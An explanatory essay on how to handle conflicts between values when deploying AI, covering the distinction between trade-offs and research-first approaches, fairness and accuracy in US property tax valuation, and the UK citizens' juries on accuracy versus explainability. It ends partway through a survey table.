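# When to trade one value against another in AI deployment, and when to do more research first

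## Two ways to handle a conflict between values

In AI ethics, a tension is any conflict in which pursuing one value seems to require giving up some of another, whether or not it actually does. For example, a machine-learning model trained on many scans and medical histories can help doctors find dangerous conditions earlier, but to build one, a hospital has to share its patients' records, and the patients lose some privacy. Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* that Google DeepMind and London's Royal Free Hospital faced this conflict when they worked together on the early diagnosis of acute kidney injury.

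*Ethical and societal implications of algorithms, data, and artificial intelligence* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019), a report for the Nuffield Foundation, describes a hypothetical public hospital that is short of money and gives a private company access to patients' scans, medical histories and behavioural data in return for a diagnostic algorithm. The algorithm only works if the data are plentiful and easy to transfer, which makes it hard to predict what later users will do with them. It is therefore hard to guarantee privacy or to ask patients for meaningful consent.

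The hospital can respond in two ways. Under the trade-off approach, the people responsible decide openly which value gets priority, and by how much. On that basis, they either deploy the model and accept a somewhat higher risk of a privacy breach in return for earlier diagnoses, or turn the company down. If they deploy it, they may give up privacy the hospital could have kept. Under the research-first approach, they hold the model back, or limit its use, while researchers look for a way to get the earlier diagnoses without exposing the records. Current patients miss out on earlier diagnoses while the hospital waits. The better approach depends largely on whether the two values have to conflict.

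### Why a list of principles is not enough

Codes of ethics are one place to look for answers to such questions. Many appeared in 2017 and 2018, from professional bodies, a committee of the UK House of Lords, companies such as Google, and the researchers and others who signed the Asilomar AI Principles. They overlap a good deal, and the digital ethics scholars Josh Cowls and Luciano Floridi proposed that many of them reduce to five principles. Four come from medical ethics: autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. The fifth is explicability, meaning that people can understand an AI system and hold someone to account for it.

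Whittlestone and colleagues think these lists are useful as a starting point and checklist, but doubt that a list can tell anyone what to do. Many of the principles are too general to guide action. Almost everybody can agree that AI should benefit humanity, because agreeing commits them to very little. A pledge not to develop autonomous weapons does guide action, but it applies to only one sector and many people reject it. Two groups can also endorse the same principle while disagreeing politically about what a word such as "fairness" means. The similarity between the lists may also reflect less real agreement than it seems to, since the groups that wrote them had often read the same papers.

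The most important objection here is that principles conflict when applied. The House of Lords committee held that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless the system can fully explain its decisions. Read literally, that would rule out a diagnostic model that is more accurate than doctors but that nobody can fully explain, even if every patient wanted to use it. In the hospital's case, a code that contains both "benefit patients" and "respect privacy" gives the managers no way to rank the two. The Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI calls for readers to interpret its principles consistently so that they don't conflict. Whittlestone and colleagues observe in the Nuffield report that it is unclear how anyone is supposed to do this.

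Medical ethics has dealt with the same problem for decades. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who popularized the four principles of medical ethics, hold that the principles need to come with an account of how to apply them to specific situations and how to balance them when they conflict. Whittlestone and colleagues want AI ethics to do the same work, starting from the tensions that arise in particular projects.

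### Three kinds of dilemma

Whittlestone and colleagues use "tension" to mean a conflict between pursuing two values in a particular application of technology. The values themselves need not be opposed. Efficiency and privacy, for example, are usually compatible but conflict when a service runs on personal data. They therefore first ask which of three kinds of conflict people are facing.

A true dilemma is a tension that no practical solution can remove, because the acts that serve one value damage the other. Their example is Sophocles's Antigone, who owes her dead brother a burial and owes obedience to the king who has forbidden it. They suggest that some automation may pose a true dilemma, if using a technology at all means that people stop exercising a skill worth having. In a true dilemma, somebody has to give one value priority, and the remaining question is how to do so legitimately.

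A dilemma in practice arises from current limits on knowledge, tools, time or money. For example, nobody may yet know how to run a highly efficient public service on personal data while keeping those data fully private, but nothing in the two aims shows that it is impossible. An organisation can either use the technology as it stands, which means making the same kind of trade-off as in a true dilemma, or delay using it and invest in research.

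A false dilemma looks like a forced choice, but another option exists, such as a better method or a delay. For example, a company may announce that its customers have to give up privacy when it has never properly studied how to reach its goals without that. The remedy is to find the other option and take it. Real cases can mix all three kinds, because the people affected hold different values and some of those values may be easier to reconcile than others.

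When a trade-off is unavoidable, businesses and governments usually turn to cost-benefit analysis. They convert all the gains and losses of each option to one scale, usually money, and compare the totals. This method is clear and produces useful data. Whittlestone and colleagues would use it as one input but would not base the decision on it alone, mainly because values are vague and hard to measure. They favor public deliberation, in which small groups of citizens work through a controversy with the help of experts and moderators. It aims to hear everyone with a stake, find trade-offs compatible with people's rights, and reach a decision that its makers can defend in public even if it is imperfect. Such exercises were still uncommon for AI in 2019.

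### The problem of delay

The scheme is weak in how it treats time. Delay is one of the options that can make a dilemma false, because an organisation that does not have to deploy a technology today can wait for a better one without sacrificing either value. But the time available also helps define a dilemma in practice, and holding off is one of the two responses to it. The same hospital therefore faces a dilemma in practice if its managers believe they must have the model this year, and a false dilemma if they believe they can wait three years, even though the scans, the algorithm and the risk to privacy are the same.

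Deadlines are very often somebody's decision. A company picks the date its offer expires, and a hospital is short of money partly because a government set its budget. Similarly, *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* argues that moral conflicts in emergencies often arise from bad decisions in the immediate past, and that governments that had cut healthcare budgets made such conflicts more likely once the virus arrived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* distinguishes dilemmas that the world imposes on people from dilemmas that people bring on themselves, for example by making two promises they know to be incompatible. A hospital that signs a contract with a fixed launch date, before anyone has looked into protecting the records, comes close to having made two such promises. Breaking the contract would cost money, but the deadline is still a poor basis for telling patients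 that there was no alternative.

The word "false" can also suggest that delay does no harm. Sometimes it does almost none. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates considers a man who has borrowed a weapon from a friend who is now out of his mind. The borrower ought to return what he owes and ought to prevent harm, and he can do both by giving the weapon back later. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, by contrast, a concentration camp guard tells a mother that one of her two children will die, that she must choose which, and that both will die if she refuses, so waiting leads to the worst outcome. The hospital case falls somewhere in between, since choosing to delay does lasting harm to patients whose kidneys fail while researchers work on privacy.

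Whittlestone and colleagues acknowledge this in both works, where they describe the decision to wait as involving a further tension between short-term and long-term interests, because people must decide how long to postpone a technology's benefits in order to resolve the conflicts it creates. They add that an organisation can do some of both, by making the necessary trade-offs where using the technology is relatively unproblematic and paying for research into the other cases. For instance, the hospital might build a first model from the records of patients who have agreed to it while funding work on methods that need less data.

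This answer is sensible but incomplete. It leaves open how long to wait, and how much research is enough before waiting becomes an excuse. What counts as a "false dilemma" can also still change. It seems better to separate two questions. The first is whether any known or foreseeable method could serve both values, which only technical evidence can answer. The second is why anyone must deploy now, who decided that, and who loses if they wait. An organisation that doesn't separate them can present its own timetable as a fact about the technology. Its critics can treat the mere possibility of a better method as proof that waiting would do no harm.

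### The Pareto frontier

The Pareto frontier, an idea from economics and engineering, makes the technical question easier to think about. It is the set of options from which nobody can improve one value without worsening another. Suppose a hospital compares four arrangements by the number of dangerous cases its doctors catch early and the share of patient records that never leave the building. The figures are invented.

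| Arrangement | Cases caught early, out of 100 | Records that stay in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 60 | 100% |
| Model built from a well-chosen sample of records | 75 | 70% |
| Model built from a badly chosen half of the records | 70 | 50% |
| Model built from all the records | 85 | 0% |

The badly chosen half lies below the frontier. Switching to the well-chosen sample would let the hospital catch five more cases and keep more records at home. If managers who use the badly chosen half tell patients that better diagnosis requires less privacy, they are offering a false dilemma.

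The other three arrangements lie on the frontier. Going from no model to a model built from the sample catches 15 more cases early and exposes 30% of the records. Going on to a model built from all the records catches another 10 and exposes the remaining 70%. Choosing among these three means giving up some of one value to get more of the other. The right choice can't be read from the table, because it depends on how much catching a case early matters compared with keeping a record private, and people disagree about that.

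Now suppose that researchers work out how to train a model inside the hospital, so that no records leave, and that it catches 82 cases. The new method protects privacy as well as having no model does and catches far more cases, and it beats the sample on both privacy and diagnosis. The frontier now consists of the new method and the model built from all the records. The hospital still has to choose between them, but refusing to let any records out now means missing three cases that full sharing would have caught, instead of 25.

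The frontier shows only what people can do with the methods they know, so a dilemma in practice looks the same in the table as a true dilemma. To tell them apart, someone has to find a better method or prove that none can exist, as mathematicians have done for certain definitions of fairness. The two columns also measure the values only roughly. A percentage of records gives a broken wrist and a psychiatric history the same weight as losses of privacy, so an option can look better in the table but be worse for the patients.

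### Obligations that remain after the choice

Philosophers were arguing about conflicts of this sort long before anyone built a diagnostic model, and many of them denied that true dilemmas exist. Immanuel Kant, John Stuart Mill and W. D. Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory leaves no room for them. There is a short argument on their side. Write O for "ought to" and C for "can". In a true dilemma someone ought to do A and ought to do B but cannot do both:

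OA, OB, and not C(A and B).

In a true dilemma, a person ought to do each of two things but cannot do both. If a person who ought to do each of two things ought to do both, and "ought" implies "can", then the person can do both, which is a contradiction. Defenders of true dilemmas reject one of these two principles. Their opponents accept both and hold that the person is only obliged to do one or the other.

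In 1980, the philosopher Ruth Marcus argued that true dilemmas can arise even when the rules behind them are consistent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. Marcus counts a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. For example, a defence lawyer must keep a client's confidences and be candid with the court. These duties conflict when the client commits perjury, but they would not conflict in a world without perjury, so the conflict does not show that either rule is mistaken. The lawyer still faces the conflict in this world. Marcus concluded that, if conflicts come from circumstances, people have a second-order duty to arrange their lives and institutions so that they can meet all their obligations.

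This gives a moral reason, as well as a prudential one, to do the research first. A hospital that shares records because it has no better method may be making the right choice, but on Marcus's view it still has a reason to work towards not having to choose.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum reaches a similar position in *The Costs of Tragedy* (2000) by separating two questions. Every choice raises what she calls the obvious question, which is what to do. Some choices also raise the tragic question, which is whether any of the available options is free from serious moral wrongdoing. Asking the tragic question is worthwhile even when the answer is no, because it leads people to think about how to design a society in which such choices come up less often. Cost-benefit analysis helps only with the obvious question, and it tends to hide the tragic one because a favourable total makes it seem that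 there is nothing left to discuss.

Marcus and other philosophers use the term moral residue for the duty left unfulfilled after such a choice, even if the choice was justified. The guilt people feel in these cases is doubtful evidence that true dilemmas exist. Some treat it as evidence because guilt is only appropriate when someone has done wrong, but an onlooker cannot tell guilt from regret by how strong the feeling is. An army medic who must amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will feel intense regret about the pain, despite having done nothing wrong.

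The practical point still holds despite this objection. Ross, who did not believe in true dilemmas, thought that someone who breaks a minor promise in order to help a person in need should still make it up to the person they let down. By the same reasoning, a hospital that rightly decides to share its records would owe its patients something afterwards. That seems to include at least an honest account of what it gave up on their behalf and some effort to give up less next time.

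### Innovation as a way out

Marcus's duty does not specify how to rearrange the world. Three philosophers at Delft University of Technology, Jeroen van den Hoven, Gert-Jan Lokhorst and Ibo van de Poel, argue that engineers can do much of the rearranging. Their paper, reprinted in PDH Academy's *Engineering Ethics* (2014), starts from moral overload, an idea they take from the economist Timur Kuran. Each of a person's values sets a minimum that an acceptable option has to reach, and the person is morally overloaded if no feasible option reaches every minimum. The cause may be quite ordinary, as in an example from *What Do We Have to Lose?* in which a man called Jaap believes he ought to join a protest in the United States but cannot afford the flight.

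Suppose the hospital's managers are committed to catching at least 80 cases and keeping at least 90% of the records in the building. None of the four original arrangements does both, so the managers are overloaded. Kuran describes several ways people cope: they may lower a minimum for the occasion and make up for it later, avoid the situation altogether, or revise their values permanently. If the managers lowered their minimums to 75 cases and 70% of records, the well-chosen sample would become acceptable, which is a simple example of the trade-off approach. Van den Hoven and colleagues think Kuran left out a strategy, which is to enlarge the set of options. The method that trains the model inside the hospital catches 82 cases and keeps every record in the building, so it meets both of the original commitments.

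They state Marcus's principle in logical notation, in which O means "it ought to be that" and M means "it is feasible that":

O((OA and OB) → M(A and B)).

In words, it ought to be the case that whenever A and B are both obligatory, we can do both. What we can do depends on technology. Someone who has promised to attend the neighbours' party and also has to look after a baby could not have done both in ancient Greece, but can today with a baby monitor. Van den Hoven and colleagues' engineering example is closer to the hospital's problem. A city deciding whether to put ordinary cameras everywhere has to choose between security and privacy. They believe it can have both with "smart" camera systems, which are designed to restrict the flow and availability of personal data.

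The example is logically sound, but it is not evidence that such cameras work. Van den Hoven and colleagues give no measurements of how much security or privacy a smart system preserves. When they apply the same reasoning to precision weapons, which are supposed to reconcile military effectiveness with sparing civilians, they concede that someone must separately establish whether the weapons do so. The same caution applies to cameras and to any claim that a new technique has ended a trade-off. *Safe by Design Regulation for Academic Experimentation and Value Conflicts* also limits the strategy to practical dilemmas, in which values conflict only because of certain technical possibilities. Innovation cannot help with true dilemmas, in which the values themselves conflict.

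Van den Hoven and colleagues describe other ways in which innovation can fall short. It may improve one value and worsen another. Western farms, for example, came to produce more grain per unit of land but less per unit of energy. Innovation may also solve the technical part of a problem and leave the main part unsolved, as when people treat world hunger as a shortage of production although it has more to do with the distribution of food, income and land. New options can also create new conflicts. Nuclear power reduces greenhouse gas emissions but leaves waste that later generations will have to store for thousands of years, and engineers are now studying new reactor types and fuel cycles to address this. Prenatal tests gave parents a new decision to make about whether to continue a pregnancy. Van den Hoven and colleagues ask whether developing such a technology satisfies Marcus's principle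 at all, but they do not answer the question.

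## Property tax valuation: accuracy and fairness improve together

*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) found that when better data changed both the accuracy and the fairness of US property tax valuations, both nearly always improved. A valuation is a prediction of a home's price, and it determines how much tax the owner pays. People who build predictive models often assume that a fairer model has to be less accurate, and researchers have found that pattern in criminal justice, child welfare, hiring and advertising.

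### How a tax meant to be proportional becomes regressive

Property taxes fund much of what American local governments do, including schools, roads and fire departments. An assessor, usually a county official, estimates what each home would sell for. The county then charges every owner the same percentage of that estimate, apart from any exemptions, so a home worth twice as much should be taxed twice as much. In practice the tax is usually regressive, meaning owners of cheaper homes pay a larger share of their home's value than owners of expensive ones.

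Corruption caused some of this. Assessors in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, took bribes to lower the valuations of expensive properties. State laws also contribute, since 17 states cap how fast a valuation can rise, which helps owners whose homes gain value quickly. But Smith and colleagues consider poor data and crude models the largest cause today.

An assessor typically cannot see inside a home and may know little beyond its size, age and construction, while a buyer can walk through it, hire an inspector and haggle. Homes that look alike in the records therefore get similar valuations, close to the average price for such homes. If their real prices differ widely, the assessor unintentionally overvalues the cheap ones and undervalues the expensive ones.

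Suppose two houses have the same floor area and age, and the property tax rate is 1%. One house has a leaking roof, stands beside a motorway and sells for $100,000. The other has a new kitchen, is near a good school and sells for $300,000.

| What the assessor knows | Valuation and bill, $100,000 home | Valuation and bill, $300,000 home | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and age | $200,000; $2,000 | $200,000; $2,000 | 67% |
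| Size, age and neighbourhood | $130,000; $1,300 | $270,000; $2,700 | 20% |
| The true price | $100,000; $1,000 | $300,000; $3,000 | 0% |

When the assessor knows only size and age, the owner of the cheaper home pays 2% of its price in tax and the owner of the more expensive home pays 0.67%. If the assessor also knows the neighbourhood, the rates become 1.3% and 0.9%. The county collects $4,000 either way. More accurate valuations make the tax fairer because valuation errors caused the unfairness.

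### How the study measured accuracy and fairness

Smith and colleagues bought records of 26 million sales between 2018 and 2023, covering 95% of US counties, from the data broker Cotality. They kept only sales of single-family homes between people who did not know each other, and treated the sale price as the home's true value. They compared these prices with the counties' assessments and with predictions from models they built for each county. They trained the models on earlier sales and tested them on sales from the most recent year.

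Their main measure of accuracy is the average gap between valuation and price, as a percentage of the price. If there are no exemptions, this is also the average gap between the legal tax rate and the rate owners pay. In the example, a valuation 100% too high doubles the owner's rate from 1% to 2%.

Experts disagree about how best to measure regressivity, so Smith and colleagues used three measures. The price-related differential takes the average ratio of valuation to price and divides it by the ratio of total valuations to total prices. A result above 1.03 counts as regressive. The invented county scores 1.33 when its assessor knows only size and age, and 1.10 once the assessor also knows the neighbourhood. The log coefficient is the slope b in the equation

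log(valuation / price) = a + b × log(price).

The Suits index measures whether cheap homes make up a larger share of total assessed value than of total sale prices. It is zero if the tax is proportional and negative if valuations fall relative to price as homes get more expensive.

### What better data achieved

The real assessments were regressive in 98% of counties, as measured by the log coefficient. Counties with smaller errors also had fairer taxes. This correlation is weak evidence that improving a county's accuracy would make its taxes fairer, because the accurate counties also tended to have more people, more sales and higher prices. Smith and colleagues therefore ran two experiments.

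For each of 2,059 counties, Smith and colleagues built one simple linear model that used three facts about a home, such as its floor area and year of construction, and another that used up to 12 more. The extra facts made a statistically significant difference to both accuracy and fairness in 908 counties, and in 907 of those both improved. However, they acknowledge that a model using only three facts is easy to improve on.

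Their other experiment is more convincing because it starts from what counties already do. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict prices from the county's existing valuations and the date of sale. Then they added free Census Bureau data on the income, education, age and employment of people living in the few streets around each property. They left out the states with caps, because a cap can keep valuations wrong however good the model is. Both measures changed significantly in 238 of the remaining 1,619 counties. Both improved in 229 of these, or 96%, while in the other nine, including King County in Washington State, one measure improved and the other worsened.

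The 96% figure covers only the 15% of counties where the Census data significantly changed both measures. About one county in seven could therefore make its tax both fairer and more accurate with free data. In the other counties, the experiment found little sign of a conflict between the two goals, but also little gain. The sales records are also imperfect. *Hidden Errors in Big Data* (Smith, Harvey and Goldin, 2026) audited two brokered property datasets and found errors large enough to shift estimates of regressivity. Such errors matter more for the claim that 98% of counties are regressive than for a comparison of two models on the same records.

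Neither experiment changed anyone's tax bill, but Cook County did replace its valuation system. It had used a separate linear regression for each township, which officials then adjusted by hand, and it switched to a machine-learning model with richer data. Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, found that average error in Chicago fell from 40% to 28% after the change in 2021, and that about half of the regressivity disappeared. Liu estimates that the valuation of a $200,000 home fell by about 19% relative to that of a $543,000 home. This would save the cheaper home's owner roughly $660 a year if the whole change came from lowering that home's valuation.

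The same system did not measurably improve fairness in the suburbs. Valuations in the northern suburbs were already fairly accurate. In the southern suburbs, prices in the cheapest neighbourhoods had nearly doubled while valuations stayed frozen, which removed some of the overvaluation before the new model was used. Prices there then stopped rising in the year the model valued them, so its valuations were too high. A county's valuations can therefore become fairer for a while without any action by the county, and adopting a better model can bring no improvement.

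### When the two could still conflict

Smith and colleagues also prove that greater accuracy does not guarantee greater fairness. They measure fairness here by how closely valuations rise with prices, on a logarithmic scale. If two models give the same average valuation, then

change in fairness = ½ × (change in spread − change in error),

where spread is the variance of the valuations and error is the average squared error. A more accurate model is less fair if its valuations are so bunched together that the spread falls by more than the error does.

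Suppose two homes sell for $180,000 each and two for $220,000 each. A careless assessor values one home in each pair $60,000 too high and the other $60,000 too low. These errors do not favour expensive homes over cheap ones. A new assessor values all four at $200,000. The error on each home falls to $20,000, but both cheaper homes are now overtaxed and both more expensive ones undertaxed. The new valuations are more accurate but also more regressive. They are arguably fairer in another way, because owners of equally valuable homes now pay the same, but measures of regressivity do not include that.

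Adding Census data usually lowered the valuations of cheap homes and raised those of expensive ones. Appeals are a more realistic source of conflict between accuracy and fairness. Between 2021 and 2023, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes in Cook County appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. A successful appeal usually corrects an overvaluation, so appeals can make valuations more accurate on average while shifting more of the tax onto people who did not appeal.

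Smith and colleagues leave open whether counties with very good models would reach a Pareto frontier. Acevedo Villena, Lu and colleagues (2026) worked with the Cook County Assessor's Office to study one such county in *Fair Property Tax*. On sales from late 2023 and 2024, the type of model the county uses explained 89% of the variation in prices, against 80% for a linear model. But its valuations fell by about 9% relative to price each time a home's value doubled, compared with under 2% for the linear model. Anyone choosing between these two models would have to give up some accuracy or some fairness.

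Acevedo Villena and colleagues then kept the county's data and type of model but changed the training to give more weight to errors on unusually cheap or expensive homes. This roughly halved the regressive trend, and the model explained as much of the variation in dollar prices as before. Its errors on a logarithmic scale, where a 10% error counts the same at any price, grew by 3%. At the strongest setting, the average error rose from about $76,000 to $82,000. So there does seem to be a trade-off, but the county could make its valuations a good deal fairer before accuracy suffered much. The correction was only partial, since the model still valued the very cheapest homes at around one and a half times their sale prices.

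Some of the remaining pattern may not be unfair. Acevedo Villena and colleagues prove that even the best possible prediction from incomplete data will tend to look too high for homes that sell for low prices and too low for homes that sell for high prices. Sale prices depend partly on luck, which the data don't capture. If a seller in a hurry accepts a low price, an accurate valuation of the house will look like an overvaluation.

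### How far the result travels

Property tax is an unusually favourable case. If fairness means taxing in proportion to value, an assessor who predicts every value perfectly also taxes everyone fairly. This does not hold for every definition of fairness. For instance, if a fair hiring model must recommend equal shares of men and women, a model that perfectly predicts who will do the job well could still be unfair. Some measures of fairness also provably conflict with each other, and greater accuracy generally does not remove the conflict unless predictions are perfect.

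Even for property, the result depends on treating sale prices as true values. Smith and colleagues cite research that found homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods valued as much as 23% below comparable homes elsewhere. A model that perfectly predicted those prices would reproduce the discount. They argue that moving valuations towards sale prices would still help, because homeowners in these neighbourhoods now pay too much tax even relative to the depressed prices. The study also doesn't examine fairness between homeowners and other property owners. *chicago tax assessor credited with some fixes to unfair system* (The Real Deal, 2025) reported that Cook County now undervalues homes overall, which could leave other property owners paying more than their share.

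There is earlier evidence from quite different settings. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four problems in which an organisation can help only a limited number of people or projects:

- mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas
- safety inspections of apartment buildings in San Jose, California
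- support for 10,000 students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador
- advice for 1,000 classroom fundraising projects in the United States that might miss their targets.

They call a model fair if it reaches the same share of those in need in every group. Their unadjusted models did not meet this standard. In Johnson County, the model reached a 50% higher share of white people in need than of non-white people. They corrected this by giving each group its own cutoff score while keeping the total number helped the same. In all four cases, this changed the share of places going to people or projects that needed them by no more than one percentage point.

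This supports the property tax result, since equal reach across groups is closer to what people usually mean by algorithmic fairness. Rodolfa and colleagues suspect the trade-off was small partly because the programmes could reach few people. When a programme can reach only the people with the highest scores, many others in real need fall just below the cutoff, so swapping a few names reduces accuracy only slightly. They expect larger trade-offs where programmes can help more people or where the data predict need much less well for some groups. A US government body may also find it hard to defend separate cutoffs by race under anti-discrimination law.

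Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Position* that many such conflicts come from how models are trained. Training for accuracy rewards a model for using any pattern that helps it predict, but a fairness rule may then require it to ignore everything connected with, say, age. In their example, a hospital predicts which patients will need to come back. Age affects both laboratory results, which are a legitimate basis for the prediction, and type of insurance, which they treat as an unfair one. Ignoring both makes the predictions less accurate, but a model that represents what causes what can ignore the insurance and still use the laboratory results.

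The idea is plausible, but Binkyte and colleagues support it only by reinterpreting earlier studies and running one simulation with invented data, where they knew the true causes because they had specified them. People would first have to agree on which causes are legitimate, and the researchers accept that some of these disagreements are about values and will remain.

### Why counties keep weaker methods

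In a 2019 survey, only 16% of assessors' offices used statistical valuation models. Many of the others used tables that give a price for each extra bedroom or square foot, or picked similar homes by hand. The survey was not representative, but it is the best information available, since few offices publish their methods. *Survey on the use of automated valuation models* (Bidanset and Rakow, 2022) reports that the most common reason for not using a model was a belief that the current method works at least as well. Smith and colleagues point to considerable evidence against this belief. About one office in five mentioned a lack of money or expertise.

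State law can also keep valuations inaccurate. Caps stop a county from quickly raising the valuations of undervalued homes. In addition, 25 states either let counties wait five or six years between valuations or set no limit, so even a good valuation can become badly outdated. In these places, owners of cheap homes may keep paying too much tax without any gain in accuracy. More research on models would help them little unless somebody also changes the law, pays for staff or persuades the assessor.

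Another reason, given by about a quarter of the offices, was that they would struggle to explain a model's valuations to taxpayers. An assessor with a price table can show an owner how much an extra bedroom added to the bill. The model that Acevedo Villena and colleagues tested combines 994 decision trees, which makes a particular valuation much harder to explain.

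## Medical and court decisions: accuracy against explanation

A homeowner who doubts a valuation can compare it with the prices of similar homes nearby. A patient who gets a surprising diagnosis, or a suspect whom a model rates as likely to reoffend, usually has nothing to compare it with and so depends more on an explanation. Many people believe that requiring explanations makes a model less accurate.

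This belief comes from the way the most powerful models work. A deep neural network turns a brain scan into a diagnosis through a very long series of small calculations. Engineers can look at each one, but Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that this doesn't help, because there are too many to survey and a single one rarely stands for anything a doctor would recognise, such as a blocked artery. A model like this is called opaque. A model is interpretable if people can follow it from the inputs to the result, as they can with a short list of rules.

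Some models are opaque only because their owners keep them secret. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Its documentation suggests that people could understand the formula if the company published it.

Explanations help people find errors. Rudin cites a neural network for reading chest x-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which describes the x-ray machine and not the patient's lungs. Explanations also help people contest decisions, because someone who knows only the result can't show that the reasoning was wrong. And they help people learn, as when a rejected job applicant finds out which skill to work on.

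### The citizens' juries of 2019

In early 2019, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, and a patient safety research centre in Manchester asked members of the public how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation. They used citizens' juries, in which a small, broadly representative group hears evidence for several days, deliberates and votes on a policy question. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two such juries, one in Coventry and one in Manchester, with 18 jurors each.

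The organisers advertised mainly on a job website, and 451 people applied. From these they chose 36 who roughly matched the population of England in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They also tried to match the results of a national survey on how comfortable people were with automated decisions. They interviewed the chosen applicants by phone to exclude anyone with expertise or a conflict of interest, and paid each juror £500 plus £25 for expenses.

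Each jury lasted five days. On the first two, jurors heard from an expert on the trade-off between accuracy and explanation, a data protection lawyer, an advocate of putting accuracy first and an advocate of putting explanations first. They spent the next two days on four scenarios:

- diagnosing strokes in the National Health Service (NHS)
- matching donated kidneys with NHS patients
- shortlisting applicants for a job at a private company
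- choosing which offenders the police should offer a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution.

In each scenario, the jurors compared the same three systems. System A was an expert system that was right 75% of the time, less often than a human expert, but anyone could trace all of its reasoning. System B was a random forest that matched human experts at 85%. People could know which facts affected its decisions, but not how. System C used deep learning and was right 95% of the time, more often than human experts, but gave no explanation. Jurors discussed the systems in small groups and then voted anonymously. On the fifth day, they answered general questions about AI decisions.

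| Scenario | System A (75%, full explanation) | System B (85%, partial explanation) | System C (95%, no explanation) | Jurors who called an explanation very or fairly important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

The two juries voted alike except on recruitment, where the Manchester jury split evenly between the three systems and 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose system B.

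In the stroke scenario, the jurors thought a fast and accurate diagnosis would save lives, and they had heard that patients seldom ask how doctors reached it. In the kidney scenario, they thought that patients mainly needed to know they had a match, and that better matching would waste fewer organs. One juror compared getting a match to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". But some worried about who would be responsible for a fatal mistake, or that doctors would defer to a machine that was nearly always right. Another concern was that data on past transplants leave out people who were too ill to get a kidney but might have benefited from one.

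In recruitment, jurors doubted that there was a single best person for a job, so accuracy mattered less to them. They also wanted rejected applicants to be able to improve. In criminal justice, they wanted offenders to know what to change. They also thought criminal justice data were more subjective and more likely to carry old biases, which an explanation would make easier to detect and challenge. Some, however, said an automated system could remove the biases of individual police officers.

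No juror wanted an explanation in every context, and only one thought AI decisions needed explaining in contexts where people would not normally explain theirs. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a law entitling everyone to an explanation could go against people's wishes and interests, and that policymakers should consider different rules for different fields. The ICO drew on the results in its guidance to organisations. The jurors' votes were not binding, but the public's weighting of values has become binding in the allocation of donated organs.

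### Invented numbers and missing options

A jury has advantages over an opinion poll. Jurors arrived worried about lost jobs, hacking and robots taking over, according to HERC's project web page, *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, and by the end they were distinguishing between kidney matching and stroke diagnosis. They also considered how much accuracy to give up for an explanation, which surveys tend to leave out. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of 170 doctors preferred explainable AI, but nobody asked them how much accuracy they would give up for it.

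However, the organisers chose the accuracy levels to give jurors a clear and consistent choice, and did not claim that real systems perform this way. In a thousand stroke diagnoses, system A would make 250 mistakes and system C would make 50. Someone who refuses to accept 200 extra mistakes for the sake of an explanation might well accept ten. We can't tell from the juries' decisions whether jurors would, because the gap was the same in every scenario.

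Jurors also had to say which of the three systems the organisation should choose in each scenario, and all 36 votes went to system A, B or C. They could not vote to delay until researchers could explain system C, or to leave the decision to people. The options were all versions of the trade-off approach, so jurors could not choose the research-first approach.

*Project explAIn* (2019), a report by the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, lists "false dichotomy" among the limitations of the juries, because some experts think that highly accurate systems can be explained, though with more difficulty. The ICO kept the forced choice between accuracy and explanation to simplify the task for jurors and to learn what they thought of accurate but opaque systems. It acknowledges that this may have led jurors to trust accuracy too much. The wording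 of the questions may also have encouraged jurors to imagine themselves as someone the system gets right rather than as a patient it misdiagnoses.

The choice of witnesses may also explain part of the difference between the fields. In the healthcare scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other two scenarios, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, but not from anyone a system might reject. McGrath (2021), in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, reanalysed the findings with additional measures and other possible forms of explanation, and argues that the juries could have reached different conclusions.

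Recruitment is a smaller weakness. The Jefferson Center, which helped design and run the juries, describes the selection as random, but 32 of the 36 jurors had answered an advertisement on a job website. People who sign up for five days of paid discussion about AI may differ from their neighbours in ways that matching by age and education doesn't correct.

After the juries, the ICO and the Turing Institute discussed the results with 57 people from companies, public bodies and charities. Participants generally did not think technical feasibility was the obstacle to explaining AI decisions. Some thought organisations used technical difficulty as an excuse when the real obstacle was cost. If they are right, some organisations gave the public a false dilemma by presenting a budget decision as a limit of the technology.

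### A larger survey with a human option

Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked 777 people in the United States whether they would accept an automated decision at all, a question the juries had left out. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four scenarios: a prison sentence, a mortgage, a job application or a health insurance premium. Participants rated a human decision and an automated one, then chose between pairs of values such as fairness and accuracy.

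| Decision | Found a human decision acceptable | Found an automated decision acceptable | Put accuracy ahead of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison sentence | 46% | 33% | 80% |
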